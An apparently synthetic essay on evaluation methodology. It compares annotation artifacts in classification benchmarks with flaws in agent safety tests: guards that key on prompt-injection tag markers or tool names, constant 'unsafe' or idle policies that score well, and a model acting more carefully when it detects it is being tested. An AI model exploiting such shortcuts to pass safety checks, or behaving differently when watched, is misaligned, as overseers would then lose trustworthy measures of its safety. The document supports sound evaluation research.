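# Limits of the analogy between classification-benchmark artifacts and agent safety evaluation

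## What classification artifacts were, and what an agent safety test is

An annotation artifact is a pattern that gets into a dataset through the way people made it and predicts the right answer without the skill the dataset was meant to test. In the late 2010s, researchers found artifacts in many standard benchmarks for language and image classifiers, systems that assign each example one label from a short list. Models could score highly by using these patterns. The researchers also developed ways to detect artifacts, chiefly by hiding part of each example from the model or testing the model on data from a new source.

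Researchers now suspect the same problem in safety tests for AI agents. An agent is a language model that acts over several steps by calling tools (a file search, an email program, a command line) and reading the results. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), for example, starts from the classification findings and looks for similar cues in agent records. An agent's safety score could be too high for the same reasons as a classification score. But agent tests differ from classification tests in several ways, and they may lack features that the classification checks relied on.

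### The hypothesis-only test

In natural language inference (NLI), a system is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis is true if the premise is. The right answer is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may or may not be puppies chasing a stick.

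These sentences come from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). They are part of the instructions to the paid online workers who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. Each worker saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The corpus had about 570,000 labelled pairs, enough to train the neural networks of the time.

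Writing hundreds of hypotheses is dull, so workers fall into routines. To contradict a caption, they can add "not" or "nobody", or say that everyone is sleeping, which rules out nearly any other activity. To write an entailment, they can replace "dog" with "animal" and drop the number. To write a neutral sentence, they can add a motive or an adjective. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, catalogued these habits and measured how much they revealed about the labels. They trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it could not be doing inference, but it still labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later corpus that drew on more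 varied kinds of text, it scored 52 to 54%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

Like word choice, the length of a hypothesis carried information about its label. Neutral hypotheses had a median length of nine words, while 60% of entailments had seven or fewer. Workers probably picked up some of their habits from the instructions. The sample answers above contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, and all three are common in the workers' own sentences.

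A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of each example, and the best-known case is the hypothesis-only model. Gururangan and colleagues also used theirs to split the test set into an "Easy" set of examples it got right and a "Hard" set of the rest. They then ran three leading NLI models on both. The best model scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. The Hard score is well above chance, so the model had learned something beyond the giveaway words, but less than its overall score suggested.

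In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten NLI datasets with a stronger neural classifier. On six of them, it scored higher than always guessing the most common label would. On one, which concerns the roles that nouns play in a sentence, it reached 86.6%, while the best published system that used both sentences scored 80.6%. On the other four, it gave the most common label every time. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people were asked to write the hypotheses. Poliak and colleagues nevertheless saw no clear rule linking how a dataset was made to how well its labels could be predicted from the hypotheses alone.

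A strong partial-input baseline shows that a dataset allows a shortcut, the name Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave to a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. It does not show that a model given the whole example uses the shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose 600 examples that a weak model had already answered correctly, mostly with the help of artifacts, and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed, leaving the sentence with the suspected artifact as it was. A model that relied on the artifact would repeat its old answer. RoBERTa, the language model they tested, usually gave the new correct answer. Its accuracy was between 75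 and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of label change, but 42% for neutral to entailment.

Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a model may be ignoring the context, not proof that it is. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), a follow-up on more tasks, was less reassuring. It found that models given the full input do sometimes rely on cues in the partial input, depending on the task and dataset. So when a partial-input score is high, researchers also need to change the evidence and check whether the model's answer changes.

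Language models have since taken over much of the writing that crowd workers used to do, and their text contains artifacts too. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and had each write a new version of part of the corpus. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86 and 96% on the machine-written versions, against 72% on the human one. GPT-4's most common contradiction was that somebody was "swimming in a pool", a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times in the roughly 134,000 training pairs of its version. Some artifacts were common to human and machine text, since a classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on the human test set. These are models from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left their output unfiltered, which most dataset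 builders would not do. Still, the experiment shows that artifacts are not limited to text written by human crowd workers.

### Backgrounds and held-out domains

The background of a photo can give away its label, much as a single word can in text. People photograph cows on grass, so in most photo collections grass predicts "cow". *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial image recogniser labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels all described water, shore or the absence of people.

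Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (*Noise or Signal*, 2020) ran the equivalent of the hypothesis-only test. They sorted photos into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle, removed the object from each picture and trained models on what remained. The models identified the missing object's class about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. To check whether ordinary models also use the background, they pasted objects onto other backgrounds. Accuracy was 6 to 22 percentage points lower with a background from a random class than with one from the object's own class, so these models did rely on the background to some extent.

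Another way to check whether a model relies on backgrounds doesn't require guessing the cue. A researcher keeps one source or setting, called a held-out domain, out of training and uses it only for testing. If the model has learned grass instead of cows, its score should fall in places without grass. Beery and colleagues ran this check with pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from other days at those locations and from nine new locations with the same species. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the background, cut both error rates by more than half, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones.

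*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) turned the practice into a benchmark of ten datasets, each with a change of domain that occurs in real use. In one, a model learns to spot tumour tissue in microscope images from several hospitals and is then tested on images from another hospital. Average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3% on the new hospital's images.

Such a drop may occur just because the new domain is harder. Ears of wheat, for instance, are harder to pick out in densely planted fields. For the wheat dataset, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included images from the test regions. It scored 63.3% there, against 49.6% for the model that had never trained on those regions, so most of the drop came from unfamiliarity with the regions. They also picked their ten datasets because the drops were large. Other real changes of domain that they examined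 caused little or no drop, and a researcher cannot tell in advance whether a new change will cause a large one.

Many groups proposed training methods to close the gap. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common testbed, DomainBed, and compared eight of these methods with ordinary training, which pools all the data and minimises the average error. They used seven image datasets, held out one domain at a time and trained 45,900 networks. No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Koh and colleagues tested three methods on their own datasets and found much the same, except on a dataset of toxic comments, where giving more weight to rare groups helped. Holding out a domain was a good way to detect that a model had learned the wrong thing, but it did not show researchers how to correct this.

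With DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also warned about how researchers choose a method's settings. If researchers choose them by looking at results on the hidden domain, that domain is no longer hidden. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked anyone who does this to disclose it.

These earlier systems were small by present standards. Nearly all of them learned one task from one training set and were then tested on a test set built by the same people.

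### One agent safety test, from scenario to verdict

An agent test has more parts than a labelled benchmark. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the tester must set up an environment and tools as well as a question, and someone must then grade the agent's output, which can be free text, code or changed files.

In an invented example, a test designer wants to know whether an office assistant respects the rules on customer data. The designer writes a scenario in which the assistant works for a small insurer. Company policy allows staff to send a customer's file only to that customer and to colleagues on the claims team. An employee asks the assistant to send Maria Lindt's file to a repair garage, which is waiting for it.

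The designer also builds a small simulated office with a folder of customer files, a contact list that records who may receive what, and an empty outbox. The environment state consists of facts like these, which the agent's actions can change or depend on. The agent can access them only through three tools: one searches the files, one looks up a contact, and one sends email.

The run begins when the model receives the policy, the employee's request and a description of the tools. Its first output might be a call to the file search. The test software carries out the call and returns the name of Lindt's file. Next the model looks up the garage and reads that it is an outside business with no clearance. The model might then send the file anyway, decline, ask the employee whether Lindt has consented, or send only the make of the car and the date of the repair. The software adds each message,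 tool call and tool result to the trajectory, which is the full record of the run.

Two other models may take part. A guard is a model that labels a step or a text as safe or unsafe. It could sit between the agent and the email tool, read the proposed message to the garage and block it. A judge is a language model that reads the trajectory after the run and gives the verdict that serves as the score. Instead of using a judge, the designer could have a short program check the outbox. The two methods can disagree, because an agent can write that it has withheld the file when it has sent it. Anthropic's engineering advice on agent tests also distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists.

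If the verdict here is "safe", the run counts toward the agent's safety score, which the designer reports as the share of safe runs across several hundred scenarios. A guard is scored more simply, by comparing its labels with existing labels on recorded steps.

Writing several hundred scenarios by hand takes a long time, so the designer has a language model, called the scenario generator, produce them. The designer uses half of them to train the agent and half to test it. Like the crowd workers, the generator repeats patterns. Nearly every forbidden request comes from a hurried employee and names an outside business as the recipient, while nearly every permitted request comes from a calm colleague on the claims team. An agent could pass almost the whole test by learning to refuse hurried requests that name an outside address, without ever consulting the contact list. In a real office, that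 agent would wrongly send the file to a calm colleague from the sales team who asked for it.

In Zhu and colleagues' terms, this test would lack task validity, because an agent could pass it without the ability the designer wanted to measure. The same mechanism let classifiers predict contradiction from the word "nobody". This is less of a concern for an agent that never trained on scenarios from the same source, but Proebsting and Poliak found overlap between human and machine writers, which suggests that changing who writes the scenarios does not remove the problem.

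The checks used on classification benchmarks seem to apply here too. The designer could show a classifier only the employee's request, without the policy or the contact list, and see whether it predicts which requests the policy forbids. Or the designer could test the agent on scenarios written by someone else.

### Six assumptions

Researchers learned something about NLI models and camera-trap classifiers from those checks because the tests had certain properties, most of them too ordinary to need stating at the time. Six of these properties matter for agents.

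1. The label is fixed with the input. The couch sentence contradicts the running dogs whenever anybody asks. That is why Gururangan and colleagues could take away the premise and still mark the answer against the original label. In the insurer's office the right action depends on what the contact list permits at the moment of sending, and somebody may edit the list while the agent is working.

2. Examples do not depend on the model's earlier answers. A classifier that gets one pair wrong faces the same next pair as every other classifier, so researchers can count errors singly and compare models on identical items. An agent that opens the wrong file at step two has something different in front of it at step three.

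3. No single answer scores well throughout. A constant policy is a system that gives the same response to every input, and on SNLI it gets about a third of the marks. This never held everywhere, even in NLI. Among the datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined, the commonest label alone scored anywhere from 34 to 85%, and at 85% the hypothesis-only model did no better than the constant answer. Comparison with the commonest label at least made such cases visible. If the insurer's test contains only forbidden requests, an assistant that declines everything scores 100%.

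4. Someone independent of the item's author can check the label. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each of 56,951 SNLI pairs. The majority label matched the author's for 91.2% of them, and the vote was unanimous for 58.3%. The author's own label counted as one of the five votes, so the independence was imperfect. A check of this kind also finds only wrong labels. It leaves artifacts in place, because an example that contains one can be perfectly correct. In an agent test, the language model that wrote the scenario may also be the judge of the run.

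5. Another dataset can test the same task. SNLI and several other corpora ask the same question with the same three labels, so a model from one can sit the test of another. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, did this with a strong NLI model that had learned from SNLI. It scored 87% on SNLI itself, 62% on MultiNLI, and 52% and 46% on two corpora whose makers had paired the sentences automatically. A hypothesis-only model from SNLI still had some predictive power on one of those two and almost none on the other, where the habits of MultiNLI's writers pointed slightly the wrong way. Even here the match was rough, since one corpus used a five-point scale of likelihood that researchers had to convert into three labels. Two agent benchmarks that both have "safety" in the title may have much less in common than that.

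6. The system does not react to being tested. A bag-of-words classifier gives the same output for the same sentence in a benchmark and in a product, and it has no means of telling the two apart. A language model reading about Maria Lindt's file may notice that the office holds three documents and an empty outbox. If it is more careful in an office that looks fake than in a real one, its score describes only how it behaves under test.

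## Labelled records for safety guards: where the comparison holds

The guard is the component of an agent safety test most like an NLI model. It reads the agent's record so far and the tool call the agent proposes next, then picks a label. Demirkiran and Ernstberger asked three questions about two collections of labelled steps: whether a crude cue can predict the labels, whether guards' decisions correlate with the cue, and whether a guard's decision changes when the tester changes only the cue. A yes to either of the first two questions is a reason to ask the next one, but only the third tests whether the cue affects the guard's decision.

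### How the steps got their labels

Both collections belong to TS-Bench, which Mou, Xue and colleagues built in *ToolSafe* (2026) to test guards on single tool calls. They recorded GPT-4o and other language models working through the tasks of two existing agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentHarm, then split the recordings into steps.

AgentDojo-Traj has 1,220 steps from four simulated settings: a bank, a travel service, an office workspace and the messaging service Slack. The user's requests are harmless, but some of the material the agent reads contains planted instructions to do something else, an attack called prompt injection. AgentHarm-Traj has 731 steps from 197 interactions, each made up of all the steps recorded under one task. Here the danger comes from the user. For example, one user wants a video about nature and a post on X to go with it, while another wants the agent to make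 a fake video of two politicians talking and post it as real.

Mou and colleagues labelled the steps by rule. In AgentDojo-Traj, a call that serves the user's task is safe. A call that serves the planted instruction is unsafe if it changes something in the environment; otherwise, they left it out as ambiguous. In AgentHarm-Traj, every call for a harmless request is safe, and every call for a harmful request is either "unsafe" or "potentially unsafe". Their main scoring, strict mode, counts both as unsafe.

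These rules are reasonable, but they produce regularities in the labels. A call to a read-only tool can appear in AgentDojo-Traj only with the label "safe". In AgentHarm-Traj the strict label depends on the request alone, so a guard that judged every request correctly could label all 731 steps correctly without examining any tool calls. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found the same pattern in the released files, where the steps are divided into a harmful and a benign subset and the subset determines all 731 labels. A guard may not be given the subset's name, and so may be unable to use it as a shortcut, but it is always given the request.

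### Predicting the labels

AgentDojo wraps its planted text in a pair of tags with the word "information" in capitals, which Demirkiran and Ernstberger call the marker. All 352 unsafe steps have the marker in their history, and so do 321 of the 868 safe ones. A rule that calls every marked step unsafe therefore catches every unsafe step, a recall of 1, but only 352 of its 673 alarms are right, a precision of .523. The F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P*+*R*), is .687 here. Demirkiran and Ernstberger then added a second condition, that the tool's name starts with one of eleven verbs such as "send", "delete" or "update", and F1 rose to .802. They settled on the verbs after a first look at the data, which probably raised the score a little, but the result is unsurprising because the labelling rule kept calls that change nothing out of the unsafe class.

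An even simpler method, a lookup table, did better. For each tool, it stores the label that the tool's calls most often had in the training portion, and it ignores everything else about the step. It reached an F1 of .901 on other interactions from the same four settings. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained specifically for this kind of work, scored .862 on AgentDojo-Traj. The comparison is unfair to TS-Guard, which had not trained on any AgentDojo labels, but it shows that a system can score well on these steps using very little information about them.

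Demirkiran and Ernstberger then held out one whole setting at a time, as Beery and colleagues had held out camera locations, and the table's F1 fell to .495. The cause is simpler than with the cameras, because only 211 of the 1,220 steps use a tool that also occurs in another setting. For the other 1,009, the table has no entry and defaults to "safe", so it misses all 209 unsafe steps among them. It labelled nearly all of the 211 familiar steps unsafe, and its balanced accuracy on them (the average of the share of unsafe steps caught and the share of safe steps let through) was .508, while guessing gives .5. A real guard can read the description of a tool that was not in its training data, so its score should not fall this far. But a guard trained on steps from these four settings could score .9 on the mixed test by memorising 51 tool names, and only testing on a held-out setting would reveal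 that.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a smaller fall in performance for working classifiers, which read a language model's internal activations to detect malicious prompts. The training data came from 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, some of them from agents' tool results. When every dataset contributed prompts to both training and test, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of .996. (The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one.) When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the AUC was .912. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so recognising one of these datasets was enough to classify its prompts, and a separate classifier identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. This can't fully explain the gap, which was 12.5 points across five datasets that contained both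 kinds of prompt. Several standard remedies failed to close it, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's work would suggest.

Single words can also reveal a lot about the label in safety data, as "nobody" and "sleeping" did in the crowd workers' writing. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that widely used public sets of harmful prompts contain far more overtly alarming words than real attackers would use. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a classifier with access only to word and word-pair frequencies reached an AUC of .90 to .98 on data for detecting toxic text and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safety training. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) examined the training data of WildGuard, a guard for prompts, and found that the strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark and the words "I",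 "What", "How" and "can". The safe examples tend to be questions and the harmful ones commands.

### From a predictable label to a cue that a guard uses

Language researchers have found that a partial-input baseline, which predicts labels from only part of the input, provides weak evidence whether it succeeds or fails. Srikanth and Rudinger found that RoBERTa usually followed the context even where the label could be predicted from the hypothesis alone. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a dataset can be full of artifacts even when a partial-input baseline fails on it.

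Their demonstration puts one code word in the premise and one in the hypothesis, chosen so that A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction, A with D means neutral, and so on through nine combinations. A model needs both code words to do better than chance, and with both it can get every answer right without understanding any English. Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI by giving a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, which is useless to a human reader in most cases. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the examples that had counted as hard.

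The AgentDojo rule is an example of this. It combines a marker in the history with a verb in the proposed call, and the two together predict the label better than the marker alone. A tester who showed a classifier only the proposed call would miss this rule and could mistake a modest score for evidence that the dataset was clean.

To test the guards themselves, Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared how often seven of them blocked safe steps with the marker and safe steps without it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025, blocked 239 of the 321 marked steps and 2 of the 547 unmarked ones, a gap of 74 percentage points. The gap was 10.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, a compact OpenAI model, and between 3.6 and 5.6 points for the other five guards. Mou and colleagues had seen the same tendency in GPT-4o, which caught every unsafe step in AgentDojo-Traj but blocked so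 many safe ones that its overall accuracy was only 56%. They concluded that injected text in the history is enough to trigger many guards.

That may be right, but a correlation cannot establish it. Marked and unmarked steps also differ in the request, the history and the arguments of the call, and some marked steps may look riskier for good reasons. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how often prompt filters flag harmless prompts, shows how far off such a comparison can be. LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% of ordinary prompts and 58.5% of a set of 113 that contained words common in attacks. With those words removed from the same 113 prompts, it still flagged 47.7%, so the words accounted for about 11 points of the 49-point difference and something else about the prompts accounted for the rest. Removing the words mattered much more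 for ProtectAIv2, whose rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, and hardly at all for Deepset.

### Changing only the cue

Answering the third question requires comparing the same step with and without the change. Demirkiran and Ernstberger picked 64 steps from AgentDojo-Traj, eight safe and eight unsafe from each setting, all with the marker, and made four edited versions of each. In the first, they replaced "information" in the tags with "untrusted external content" and left the text between the tags unchanged. In the second, they replaced each tool's name with a meaningless code but kept its description and arguments. The third combined both changes. The fourth was a placebo that changed only the spacing and line breaks of the data file. They fixed the selection of steps before running any guard on the edited versions, so they could not choose the steps that gave the best results.

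The test includes a placebo because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Luna's verdicts on identical inputs disagreed in 6 to 7% of comparisons, so a single run of each version would have shown several changed decisions that the edit did not cause. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore ran every version three times, for 960 calls per guard, and mixed the order so that any drift in the service would affect all versions alike. They had chosen Haiku because it had the largest gap in the second test, so it was likely to show an effect, but its results are a poor guide to guards in general.

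| Edit | Change in Haiku's blocking (points) | 95% range | Steps blocked less / more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags reworded | −8.33 | −15.05 to −2.49 | 6 / 0 |
| Tool names replaced by codes | +11.46 | 2.69 to 20.59 | 2 / 9 |
| Both | −2.60 | −8.99 to 2.99 | 5 / 2 |
| Placebo | −1.56 | −6.78 to 2.78 | 2 / 2 |

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so only its false alarms varied. It blocked about 53% of the safe steps in their original form, 36% with the reworded tags and 76% with coded tool names. Subtracting the placebo effect leaves changes of −6.77 and +13.02 points, and neither uncertainty range includes zero. Haiku's measured accuracy as a guard was 73%, 82% or 62%, depending on wording that Demirkiran and Ernstberger had meant to be irrelevant.

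The first effect is odd because Haiku became less suspicious even though the new tags warn the reader more plainly than the old ones. Perhaps an explicit warning helps Haiku disregard the enclosed text and judge the call on its own, or perhaps Haiku's training data included published attacks that used the original tags. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Luna got the same 64 steps on the same schedule. Its blocking changed by 0.00 points with the reworded tags and by 1.04 points with the coded names. The ranges are about three points either way, so a small effect is still possible, but Luna showed no effect the size of Haiku's. Anyone relying only on the second test, where Luna had a gap of 10.5 points, would have reported a shortcut that did not appear in the third. An 8-bit copy of TS-Guard, which always gives the same answer to the same input, changed its decision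 on 3 of the 64 steps when the tags changed.

The older checks for classification benchmarks work on these records because each record is complete before the guard reads it. No tool runs during the test, so, as in SNLI, the label is fixed with the input and a wrong verdict on one step does not change the next. A tester can hold out a setting or reword a tag and still know the correct answer. The comparison holds largely because guard testing is itself classification, with a longer premise. This is useful because guards are a common safety measure, and testers can apply the older checks to them with little change. The comparison is still inexact in two places.

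### A cue that is also evidence

In SNLI, the word "nobody" should not determine the answer, because the task is to compare two sentences. The marker, however, indicates that some of the text came from outside, and a guard that is supposed to catch prompt injection should take that into account. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore decline to call the marker spurious.

Grass in the background can help someone identify a cow in a blurred picture, but it doesn't determine whether the animal is a cow. The origin of an instruction, however, is part of what makes an agent's action safe or unsafe. The same transfer is proper if the user asked for it and theft if the instruction came from a planted email. A tester therefore can't remove the origin from a record and expect the label to remain correct. The tester can only vary how the record expresses the origin, and someone must then judge whether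 the new wording means the same thing.

Srikanth and Rudinger addressed that problem by having one of them edit the examples and the other label them without seeing the old label or the intended new one. The two agreed well (a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of .76 to .78). Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not check their edits this way. They admit that the new tags change what the record conveys about where the text came from, and that a tool with a code for a name might reasonably make a guard more cautious. Some of Haiku's 11 points may therefore be a fair response to a call that looks stranger.

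If a guard loses correct answers when a cue is removed, that shows only that the cue went with the label in the test data. Tasawong and colleagues tried something close to this test with WildGuard. They shuffled the words of each prompt, so that the keywords remained but the meaning mostly did not, ran the guard on the result, and subtracted a share of that score from the original one. With the full correction for words typical of harmful prompts, average precision over six benchmarks rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, while recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. The guard stopped rejecting some harmless prompts and started accepting some harmful ones. The lost recall does not prove that the words were real evidence of harm. Correcting for words typical of *safe* prompts also lowered precision, from 69.2% to 65.1%, even though one such cue, the question mark, does not make a request harmless. Whether the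 guard should use a cue depends on what its operator wants it to do.

The reverse test keeps the cue and changes the evidence. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found some natural examples in AgentHarm-Traj, 16 groups of steps in which the same tool call, with the same arguments, occurs under both harmful and harmless requests. TS-Guard's average risk score was .922 under the harmful requests and .413 under the harmless ones, and the order was not reversed in any group. Since the calls were the same, TS-Guard must have been responding to something else in the record. This is suggestive at most, because there were only 69 steps and no control over what else differed, but it does count against the idea that TS-Guard merely recognises tool names.

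### Steps or tasks

The second loose fit is in what counts as one example. In SNLI, an example is a pair of sentences, but an agent's task can take one step or a dozen. The 72 harmful interactions in AgentHarm-Traj average 7.29 steps each, and the 125 benign ones average 1.65. Unsafe steps therefore make up 72% of all steps, although only 37% of the interactions are harmful.

On the 731 steps, TS-Guard has an F1 of .902, compared with .836 for calling every step unsafe. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave each interaction the same total weight, the F1 fell to .719, although the guard's verdicts were the same and its balanced accuracy rose slightly, from .754 to .776. TS-Guard catches 97% of the unsafe steps but also blocks about 46% of the safe ones. Relatively few of the 731 steps are safe, so the correct detections far outnumber the false alarms and precision stays high. Weighting interactions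 equally makes the benign tasks count for more, so the false alarms lower precision and, with it, F1.

Scoring each step separately also gives a guard repeated credit for one judgement. The strict label depends only on the request, so a guard that recognises a harmful request at the first step effectively has the answer for the next six as well. Some of the length of the harmful interactions may even be an accident of how the records were assembled, since 57 of the 72 contain repeated step numbers and none of the benign ones do.

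Both ways of counting are valid. A company needs the first to estimate how many tool calls its staff will have to review. To estimate how many tasks the guard will handle properly, it needs something closer to the second, preferably with a more realistic share of harmless requests. Demirkiran and Ernstberger recommend reporting at least the unit that the claim is about. This difference from classification seems to be one of degree, because a tester can remove it by weighting the same records and verdicts differently.

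## Always refusing, doing nothing or answering "unsafe": scores without discrimination

On AgentHarm-Traj, a guard that labeled every step unsafe would have an F1 of .836, not far below TS-Guard's .902. Constant policies like this one caused classification researchers little trouble, because any decent model scored well above them on benchmarks such as SNLI. In agent safety tests, a constant policy can be much more competitive, sometimes scoring higher than working models.

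### Calling every record unsafe

R-Judge tests whether a model can judge which of 571 records of agents' runs are unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran it on models from 2024 and 2025 and got usable verdicts from 21 of them. The benchmark's headline score is the F1 for the label "unsafe", which 52.7% of the records have. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score .690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between .30 and .57.

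The figure of .690 follows from the definition of F1. Suppose that a share *p* of the records is unsafe. A policy that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. A share *p* of its alarms is right, so its precision is *p*. Putting both into 2*PR*/(*P*+*R*) gives

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

For R-Judge, *p* is .527 and the formula gives 1.054/1.527, or .690. In AgentHarm-Traj, 525 of 731 steps are unsafe, so *p* is .718 and the result is .836. In AgentDojo-Traj, where 352 of 1,220 steps are unsafe, the same policy scores .448.

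An F1 therefore means little without *p*, the share of cases that are harmful. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave every interaction in AgentHarm-Traj equal weight, TS-Guard's F1 fell from .902 to .719, but its lead over a policy that always answers "unsafe" grew from .07 to .18. Only 72 of the 197 interactions are harmful, so the constant policy's F1 fell further, from .836 to .535.

F1 also gives no direct credit for clearing a safe record, which affects the score only if the model wrongly flags it. The table shows the effect on some of the models Wang and colleagues tested. The first two columns of figures are theirs, and the F1 values marked "about" are calculated from those columns.

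| Policy or model | Safe records cleared | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 0% | .50 | .690 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | .52 | about .70 |
| o3-mini | 97% | .76 | .702 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79% | .59 | about .49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | .51 | about .57 |

o3-mini and Llama 3.1 8B have equal F1 scores, but o3-mini passed nearly all the safe records and flagged a little over half of the unsafe ones, while Llama flagged almost everything. GPT-4.1 nano distinguished safe from unsafe records better than Llama did, but its F1 was about .2 lower. Wang and colleagues write that the five models scoring below a policy of always answering "unsafe" all discriminate. This is doubtful for Claude 3 Haiku, whose balanced accuracy of .51 is hard to distinguish from guessing. The other four do discriminate, but a company that chose its guard by F1 would have ranked them below a program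 that answers "unsafe" without reading the record.

### An agent that does nothing

The same thing can happen when the model acts instead of judging. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for a simulated airline or shop. It talks to a simulated customer and reads and edits a database. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. For some tasks, it also checks the agent's messages for required text.

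Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should check the ticket and decline. Declining leaves the database unchanged, and most of these tasks require no particular text. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried an agent that returns an empty response and stops. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model, passed about 35%. On the retail tasks, fewer of which involve forbidden requests, the empty agent passed 6%.

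The empty agent also benefits from τ-bench's reliability measure, which is how often an agent succeeds at the same task in all of several attempts. A real agent's score drops as the number of attempts rises, because it sometimes succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. The empty agent behaves identically each time, so its score stays at 38%. Zhu and colleagues found a policy that did slightly better. An agent that prints the entire database passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail ones, since its output contains the text the program checks for.

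τ-bench is mainly a test of competence, but these are the tasks in it that most resemble a safety test. The agent has to recognise that a rule forbids what the customer wants. The empty agent got full credit for respecting fare rules it had never read. A baseline of this kind costs almost nothing to run, and NLI researchers compared their models with the commonest label as a matter of course. Of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only one, GAIA, reported results for anything like a trivial agent, in its case a search engine.

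Several much newer models also scored below the empty agent's 38%. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% of the 50 public airline tasks, but GPT-5 passed 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%. With only five passes, DeepSeek R1 must have failed at least 14 of the 19 tasks that it would have passed by doing nothing. It probably changed bookings that it should have left alone. GPT-5's score is harder to interpret, because its 15 passes may include many of the 31 tasks that the empty agent fails, and a single percentage does not separate those from the other 19.

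Later versions of τ-bench still let an idle agent pass some tasks. Future AGI's *tau bench explained* describes a 2026 version with more than 75 task corrections, which removed wrong expected actions, ambiguous instructions and impossible constraints. Princeton researchers offer a reduced set of 26 airline tasks, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and say they dropped tasks for similar reasons: wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the airline's policy, vague descriptions and dates in the past. Neither list of problems includes tasks that an idle agent can pass.

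*Veritas* (2026), a study of the programs that check agents' work, tested for this directly. It ran an idle agent, among other candidates, on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The reference solution changes nothing in the database on 24 of the airline tasks, and the idle agent got full marks on 23 of those. The original set had 19 such tasks, so their number has not fallen. According to Future AGI, the banking tasks arrived with the 2026 version, so the *Veritas* count probably comes after the corrections.

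The leading models score well above an agent that does nothing. On OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a continuously updated run of the airline tasks, the best score on 20 November 2026 was 80%. But an agent can still earn a large share of the points by doing nothing, which makes weak agents look better than they are.

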